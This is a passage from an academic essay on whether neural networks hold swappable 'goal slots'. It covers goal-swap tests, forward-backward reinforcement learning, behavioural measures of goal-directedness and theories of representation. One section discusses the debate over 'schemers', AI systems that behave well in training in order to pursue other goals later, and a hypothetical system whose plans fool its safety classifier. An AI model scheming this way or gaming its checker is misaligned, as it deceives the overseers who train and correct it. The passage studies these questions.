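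This matters for Definition 4 because a system that pursues a goal can still fail the test. If the tester meant to replace the goal but only weakened it, continuing as before still serves the goal. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, raise the same worry about rats, which often keep some appetite for the food after being made ill. An experimenter can ask people whether they still like the snack, but a tester who has edited a network needs another way to check that the edit replaced the goal.

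### Changing the reward of a trained agent

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* applies the same design to simulated agents. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it presses a lever and then goes to the food tray. It earns nothing if it goes to the tray first or presses without going there. The food then becomes poisonous, with a reward of −1, and the last phase tests whether the agent still presses the lever.

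Whether an agent keeps pressing depends on what it stores. An agent that stores only a score for each action has learned that pressing is worth about 1. Nothing changes this score while the agent is away from the lever, so it keeps pressing when it returns. An agent that separately stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth can recalculate the value of pressing as −1, so it stops before it has ever pressed for poison.

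Engineers can also train a network to accept its goal as an input. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal for such agents as a pair (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact code for the goal, such as the coordinates of a square in a maze, and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. The policy receives *z* along with its observation. If the agent has learned to handle many coordinates, someone can enter new ones and it will immediately head for the new square.

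### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier's *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) goes further, with a method that lets an agent respond to a new reward function without any training on that function. The function may give a different number to every state of the agent's world.

The agent first explores, or learns from records of exploration, without any rewards. It trains two networks, *F* and *B*, to predict where its actions will take it. Let *M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the number of times the agent can expect to visit state *s*′ if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy, with later visits counting for less. The approximation is

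*M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*′) × ρ(*s*′).

*F* and *B* each output a short list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. ρ(*s*′) is the share of states in the training data that are *s*′. *F* also depends on the code *z*, because where the agent goes later depends on the goal it is pursuing.

When someone supplies a reward function *r*, the code for it is

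*z* = Σ ρ(*s*) × *r*(*s*) × *B*(*s*),

which is the average of *r*(*s*) × *B*(*s*) over the training data. The agent then always picks the action with the highest value of *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*. To see why, multiply the expected visits to each state by its reward and add them up. This gives the total reward the agent can expect after action *a*:

Σ *r*(*s*′) × *M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · Σ ρ(*s*′) × *r*(*s*′) × *B*(*s*′) = *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*.

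Suppose a mouse stands at a junction. Left leads to a west room and right to an east room, and neither room has an exit. If each later step counts for 90 percent of the one before, the mouse can expect 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 visits to whichever room it chooses. Suppose also that the two rooms are equally common in the data, and that *B* is (1, 0) for the west room and (0, 1) for the east room. Then *F* is (18, 0) for left and (0, 18) for right, because 18 × 1 × 0.5 = 9.

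| Reward function | *z* | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the west room | (0.5, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| 1 in the east room | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 9 |
| 1 in the west room, 3 in the east room | (0.5, 1.5) | 9 | 27 |

Only *z* differs between the rows. The weights stay the same, and the mouse takes the correct turn on its first attempt. This meets Definition 4. It also meets the same-site requirement, because *z* is one fixed place that can hold many goals.

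Goals also combine sensibly. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that could want a big cheese and a small blue one, or the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best routes for these two goals might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Adding the two codes instead adds their rewards, and the agent chooses actions for the combined reward function.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method on mazes, the video game Ms. Pacman and a simulated robot arm, where it compared well with algorithms designed specifically to reach target states. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), Touati, Rapin and Ollivier found that, with good exploration data, it reached 85 percent of the performance of agents trained on each task's reward. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni and colleagues controlled a simulated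 humanoid with a version trained partly on recordings of human movement.

If *B* gives two neighbouring squares almost the same numbers, rewarding one produces almost the same code as rewarding the other, so the method can't make the mouse prefer one square to the other. The exploration data also have to cover the parts of the world that matter for the new goal.

Some goals don't correspond to any reward function of this kind. Suppose a mouse passes two junctions on every trip, and we want it to turn left at both or right at both. If the reward for each turn is fixed and depends only on the junction and the direction, then left-left and right-right together earn as much as left-right and right-left together. So the two acceptable trips can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho report a theorem that, in any finite world of this type, such rewards can't express some divisions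 of policies into good and bad.

The method also does badly on the belief criterion. If someone bricks up the passage to the east room, *F* still predicts nine visits there for a right turn. A mouse with the code for the east room will walk into the bricks, even if a new door connects the west room to the east room. The mouse has to learn the new layout before *F* is right again. An agent can therefore have a working goal slot and still be unable to use a new fact about the world.

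Forward-backward agents show that a trained network can meet Definition 4, but engineers designed them to do so, so their success isn't evidence that a network trained to reach one corner has anything similar inside. They also practise with many codes during training, so the code for a new reward may be close to one they have already used. This doesn't count against crediting them with a separable goal, because the test concerns what a system can do now, not how it gained that ability.

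### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Freezing the weights doesn't prevent all learning. A transformer can act on a record of its recent observations, and a language model can learn a task from a few examples in its context window (the text it can process at once).

Suppose a mouse network remembers its last few runs through a maze. The tester sets an activation that she thinks holds the target, then rewards the mouse for reaching the bottom left corner, with the rewards visible to the network. In the first run, the mouse reaches that corner first 25 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four corners. By the fifth run, it does so 95 percent of the time. No weights have changed, but her edit may have done nothing, because the mouse may have tried the corners and remembered which one was rewarded.

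She can adapt the method used with the rats by hiding the rewards, clearing the network's memory before each run, and counting only the first run in each maze. If the edit changed a stored target, the mouse should do about as well in these runs as it did with its old target. If the network keeps its target in the memory she clears, she has to write the new target in again before each run, without adding anything about how to get there.

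### Goals given in a prompt

The easiest way to change what a language model does is to change its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Suppose a model moves a mouse by reading a description of the maze and naming a direction. We could prompt it to reach the bottom left corner, or to go left wherever it can and otherwise down. Either prompt would change its behaviour immediately without changing any of its weights.

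The first prompt states a goal, and the model has to work out the moves. The second states a procedure, which a model could follow even if it couldn't plan routes. On an open grid the resulting behavior would look the same, but in a maze with dead ends the procedure can get stuck. A prompt could also contain ten solved mazes, and then the model might learn the procedure from them.

The tester therefore has to restrict what the prompt may contain, as she did with the decoder when measuring the size of an edit. A fair prompt names the target and gives no route or examples, and she should write it before choosing the maze. She also needs to check that the model understands the prompt. Some participants in the experiment by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues seemed to be acting out of habit when they had misread an instruction, and a model could fail for the same reason.

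Even a model that passes with fair prompts may keep another goal unchanged. A taxi driver changes destination with every passenger but still wants to earn a living. Eder and Dignath make a related point about a man who drinks a beer every evening after work. He may drink it regardless of how it tastes, but drinking it can still serve his wish to enjoy the evening. Similarly, a model that heads for whichever corner the prompt names may have the goal of following instructions. Changing the corner shows that the corner is separable, but it doesn't show whether anyone could swap that goal for another.

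### Goals that nobody can reach

A system can also fail Definition 4 because it has a real goal but no way to change it. Outcome devaluation works because a rat already has a way to change what it wants, which is to eat something and fall ill. A network trained to reach one corner may store its target in a form that its planning routine can use, but have no input that changes the target, because its training never required one.

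The tester then has to find the target inside the network and overwrite it with a new one. If the target is spread over 1,000 units, she may search for years without success. Yet the network might still plan a route to its corner in every new maze and recover whenever someone blocks the way. It would fail the test only because nobody knew how to edit it.

A researcher could retrain the network on some goals to look for a goal slot and hold back another goal for the test, as suggested for the Craftax agent. Under Definition 4, she must also write in the held-back goal without training the network on it. If the network heads for that goal on its first run, she has good evidence of a goal slot. If it doesn't, she may have picked the wrong place, or the network may not have a goal slot.

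An undiscovered goal slot still passes the swap test, because Definition 4 requires only that some edit would work. But testers can report only the edits they have tried.

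## What follows for goals in networks if no condition suffices

Each of the four conditions excludes some networks that have only habits, but each also depends on a choice that the test doesn't determine, such as which skills count as general or how freely the tester may redescribe a network. Someone who accepts this can grade networks instead of passing or failing them, judge goals by behaviour alone, or deny that there is a fact about a network's goals.

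### Separability as a matter of degree

Grading networks by how much retraining they need to change goals answers most of the trivialization objection. Even if retraining can redirect every network, some need more of it than others. Measuring that difference is informative, just as weighing objects is informative even though every object has a weight.

A tester could grade a network by how short an edit it needs, how many goals it can take, and how much of its old skill survives. The trouble is that these scales can disagree. Suppose three mouse networks live in a maze with 1,024 possible targets:

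| Network | Length of the edit | Targets it can reach | Share of skill that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight complete tables and a switch | 3 bits | 8 | 1.00 |
| Planner with a register and learned shortcuts | 310 bits | 1,024 | 0.97 |
| Planner with a register, but clumsy far from its old target | 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.60 |

The network with the switch is the easiest to change and keeps the most skill, but it can be given the fewest goals. So none of the three networks has the most separable goal by every measure.

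Many useful measures have the same problem. Suppose one forest has ten species of tree, but 91 percent of the trees belong to one species and 1 percent to each of the others. Another has five species, with 20 percent of the trees in each. The first forest is more diverse if we count species. But two trees picked at random belong to different species 17 percent of the time in the first forest and 80 percent of the time in the second. Ecologists use both kinds of measure, and which one matters depends on what they want to know.

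The same goes for networks. Someone who wants to use Wentworth's method needs a network that can be given a target nobody planned for, so the number of goals matters most to her. Someone worried about accidental changes would care more about how short the edit is. Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of scale. A planner with a ten-bit register, all 1,024 targets and no loss of skill is at least as good as the second and third networks on every scale. The Craftax agent, which seemed to need different weights for different goals, would get a low grade for how many goals one place can hold, without anyone having to declare that it has no goals.

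Grades still give no yes-or-no answer to whether a particular mouse has a goal or only behaves as if it did.

### Judging goals by behaviour

Another option is to give up on finding goals inside networks. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and colleagues work from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. Their measure works as follows:

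1. Choose a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number.
2. For every level of success that is possible, from the worst to the best, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this policy takes action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(β × *U*(*a*)), where β determines how strongly it favours better outcomes.
3. Choose the β whose policy best predicts what the system actually does.
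4. Subtract the accuracy of a blind guess.

With π_β for the policy in step 2, the score for one decision is

max over β of E[log π_β(*a*) − log(1/number of actions)],

where E is the average over the system's behaviour.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each half of the time, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A blind guess gets log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. (So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the measure ignores the direction of the preference.)

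Retraining is no threat to this measure. Suppose someone retrains the mouse that always gets the cheese, so that it always goes left:

| Policy | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "go left" |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always go left | 0 | 0.69 |

The score describes the mouse's current policy, and its definition doesn't mention edits, so the possibility of retraining the mouse doesn't affect the score. A high score also isn't guaranteed, because a mouse that moves at random scores zero for every goal, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system scores above zero for an outcome it can't affect.

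But the choice of goals again raises the worry that everything passes. With a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. For example, a mouse that turns left on even-numbered squares and right on odd ones gets a perfect score on a utility function that rewards exactly those turns. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which outcomes may count as goals, much as she had to restrict the decoder when measuring the size of an edit.

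She can also miss a goal by leaving a variable out of the utility function. Suppose a mouse goes left or right as instructed, and each instruction is given half the time. If the utility function can depend only on where the mouse ends up, the mouse scores zero, because it ends up on each side equally often. If the function can also depend on the instruction, the mouse scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

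Behavioural scores can also disagree. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a windy grid beside a cliff, and its goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the actual reward fell as the task got easier, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. When they searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and its behaviour fitted a utility function that rewarded only those.

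A more serious difficulty is that the score depends on where the system spends its time. Suppose two mice have the same policy except at the first junction, where one turns left and the other right. In the left half of the maze, the shared policy leads straight to the cheese, and in the right half, it moves the mouse at random. The first mouse scores high and the second scores near zero, although their policies differ at only one square. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nearly identical policies can get very different scores. They think that understanding the algorithm inside a network could avoid this problem, but that behavioural measures are more practical for now.

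For many purposes, a behavioural score is enough. It can be used to predict whether the mouse will go after the cheese. So can the measure by Everitt and colleagues that allows for a system's capabilities. But a behavioural score doesn't show whether there is a place in the network where a new target could be written.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a chosen model fits a system.

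Part of their case is that goals have no definite boundaries. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food, and it may want it now or be willing to wait. Each extra detail gives a slightly different goal. This matters for the swap test because if we can't say which goal the mouse had, we can't always say whether an edit changed it. If the edited mouse runs to cream cheese, it may have a new goal, or it may have wanted any cheese all along.

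They also argue from multiple realizability, the idea that very different mechanisms can do the same job. One network might reach cheese by planning and another by following a gradient of smell, so there may be no internal pattern that all cheese-seekers share. That is a good reason to doubt that one detector could find the same goal in every network, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to find in any of them. Clocks can run on springs, quartz crystals or falling weights, and each still has a part that someone can adjust to set the time. Similarly, the swap test needs only a place in the network being tested where the goal can be swapped, and that place can differ from one network to another.

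Their third argument is that the environment partly determines what a goal is, so the facts inside an agent don't fully determine its goal. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese while responding only to something yellow, and an astronaut may think she is travelling to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus.

This is a sound warning against reading a goal's full content off a network. But a goal slot could still be inside the network even if what its contents refer to depends on the world outside. A taxi driver's slip of paper with an address on it works in the same way. Which building it leads him to depends on how the city numbers its houses, so renumbering them would send him somewhere else. But the slip is still a separate object that someone can replace.

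Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals can be read from weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clusters of random points, and the tasks differed in the clusters' positions and spreads. They then used linear and non-linear probes to predict, from the raw weights, which task each network had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, both kinds of probe did no better than chance. The researchers concede that the probes' biases might explain this, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

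The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two tasks lead to different behaviour, the weights must contain the difference. Someone could find it by running each network on points from both tasks and seeing which ones it separates. (If the networks trained on the two tasks behaved alike, there would be no difference for any probe to find.)

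Raw weights are a poor input for a probe because, as with the rotated corridor network, many settings give the same function. In any network with a hidden layer, reordering the hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the output. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. A probe that learns to use the third unit's weights will therefore get a different unit's weights in the next network.

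Even a single hidden unit can defeat a linear probe. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and that one task requires the total factor *ab* to be 6, while the other requires −6:

| Task | Possible weights (*a*, *b*) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 3) or (−2, −3) | 6 |
| Second | (2, −3) or (−2, 3) | −6 |

If training finds both versions equally often, the average of each weight is zero for both tasks. No linear probe on *a* and *b* can then separate the tasks, for the same reason that the mouse with two lamps couldn't find its cheese with a one-layer network. The product of the two weights does separate them. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply, but with many units in varying orders it might need far more than 1,000 examples.

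Calling these tasks goals is also a stretch, since a classifier that sorts points isn't steering anything. Rajcic and Søgaard have better evidence in a mouse study they cite, in which El-Gaby and colleagues found cells that track progress through a task. An animal might reach its goal by representing how far along it is, without separately representing where it is going.

Their general point about frameworks still allows for objective facts. People choose which targets to consider, which edits to allow and what counts as success. Once they have chosen, it isn't up to them whether ten bits in a certain register will send the mouse to a cell it has never been sent to before.

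### Whether goals are parts or summaries

A similar question was central to a dispute about dangerous AI. Carlsmith had written a report on whether training would produce "schemers", systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. One argument he considered is that many more goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well for its own sake. Belrose and Pope (2024) objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting goals this way makes sense only if goals are basic things that explain behaviour, a view they call goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network just learns many habits that are active in different situations, and that people may then describe the result as a goal.

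The passage that Belrose and Pope quote from Carlsmith describes a picture found in some analyses, in which a "goal-achieving engine" is separate from a "goal slot". Carlsmith has his own doubts about that picture and isn't a straightforward realist about goals. But he replied that explicit goals do seem to explain some human behaviour. For example, a person buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there and can see that the flight will take her. Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as a fallback, because his and Pope's main objection was to the counting itself.

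One of their arguments comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully flexible system has to store information that is useless for its present goal. The table of steps between every pair of cells in a maze had the same drawback. Wentworth replied that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they ended up very modular. Millidge's argument is against full separation, so networks could still be partly separable, and a graded measure could describe them.

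A second argument concerns an imaginary hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The classifier looks like a goal slot, because replacing it with one that estimates costs would change the plans without changing the language model. But Belrose and Pope argue that the system wouldn't really pursue fewer lawsuits. With few proposals, its plans would mostly reflect what the language model tends to suggest. With a huge number, it would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. So a part can be easy to swap and still be a poor guide to what the whole system does.

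Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal can't change unless behaviour changes in at least one possible situation. That seems right, and it means that an edit that doesn't change behaviour in any situation isn't a goal swap. But it doesn't follow that goals are only summaries of behaviour. A thermostat's setting can't change without changing what the thermostat would do at some temperature, yet the setting is still a part of the thermostat. Belrose and Pope allow that their argument isn't conclusive, since someone could identify goals with internal states instead.

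### Goals that can't be separated from know-how

A network that clearly fails every strict version of the swap test may still have a goal if its goal and its knowledge are the same thing. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes how this could be, starting with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be a shopping list, which directs someone to buy things, or an inventory of what they have bought. If the list doesn't match the groceries in the bag, the mistake is in the bag in the first case and in the list in the second. Millikan proposes that some representations direct and describe at once, and she names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

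When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. The call both describes where the food is and directs the chicks to go there. Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to running, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, consulting a wish to eat, and working out what to do. Combining a separate belief with a separate desire takes a more sophisticated mind, so she considers representations that both describe and direct more primitive than those that do only one.

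Nobody could swap such a chick's goal without changing its knowledge of where the food is, because the same state serves as both. The same may be true of honeybees, which seem to mark the position of nectar on an inner map. If a bee uses the mark only to fly there, then moving the mark changes both where the bee takes the nectar to be and where it is trying to go. Channel 55 in the maze network might also work this way. Asking whether the edit changed the mouse's goal or its perception assumes that the network represents the two separately.

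The mouse with a table of the steps from each of 1,024 cells to its one target may have a goal of this kind. It always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number, so each number both describes the maze and guides the mouse. The mouse reaches its target from every cell, even after someone picks it up and puts it elsewhere. But moving the target by one cell changes all 1,024 numbers, because the cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and a cell that is an even number of steps from one target is an odd number from the target next to it. It would still be strange to say that the mouse wasn't trying to get anywhere.

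Heyes and Dickinson would probably say just that, because nothing in the mouse corresponds to a desire that could change while its beliefs stayed the same. Millikan instead holds that what a representation is for depends on which effects of earlier ones explain why creatures kept producing them. Hens still call because calling has fed chicks, and a call goes wrong when there is no food. For a trained network, the corresponding history would presumably be its training.

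Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if we add Millikan's claim about simple representations to the core of theories like hers, every representation turns out to be double. The category would then be trivial in the same way as the bare swap test, and it couldn't distinguish a chick from a person with separate beliefs and desires. One answer is that the reasons for believing in double representations don't depend on any particular theory of meaning, so theories like Millikan's may have to change instead.

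Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, don't locate goals in any one place either. They treat a goal as a constraint on a creature's whole field of behaviour, like the slope of a surface that guides a rolling ball, and consider it a category mistake to identify a goal with one node in a network. They also recognise that tending towards an end state isn't enough to make that state a goal. If it were, no creature could fail, and death would be the main goal of every living thing.

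Barandiaran and Rama therefore require three things of purposeful behaviour. The creature has to start acting in relation to the goal, adjust or try something else when it meets an obstacle, and stop when it has succeeded or when it makes sense to give up. The mouse with the table of distances meets part of this standard, since it recovers when someone moves it. But if someone bricks up its route, it will shuttle between the same few cells, because its table still gives the distances for the old maze. Barandiaran and Rama developed their account for living things that maintain themselves, so a network might not qualify even if it found a way round the bricks. Whether it qualified would depend on how it dealt with obstacles and success, not on whether anyone could give it a different target.
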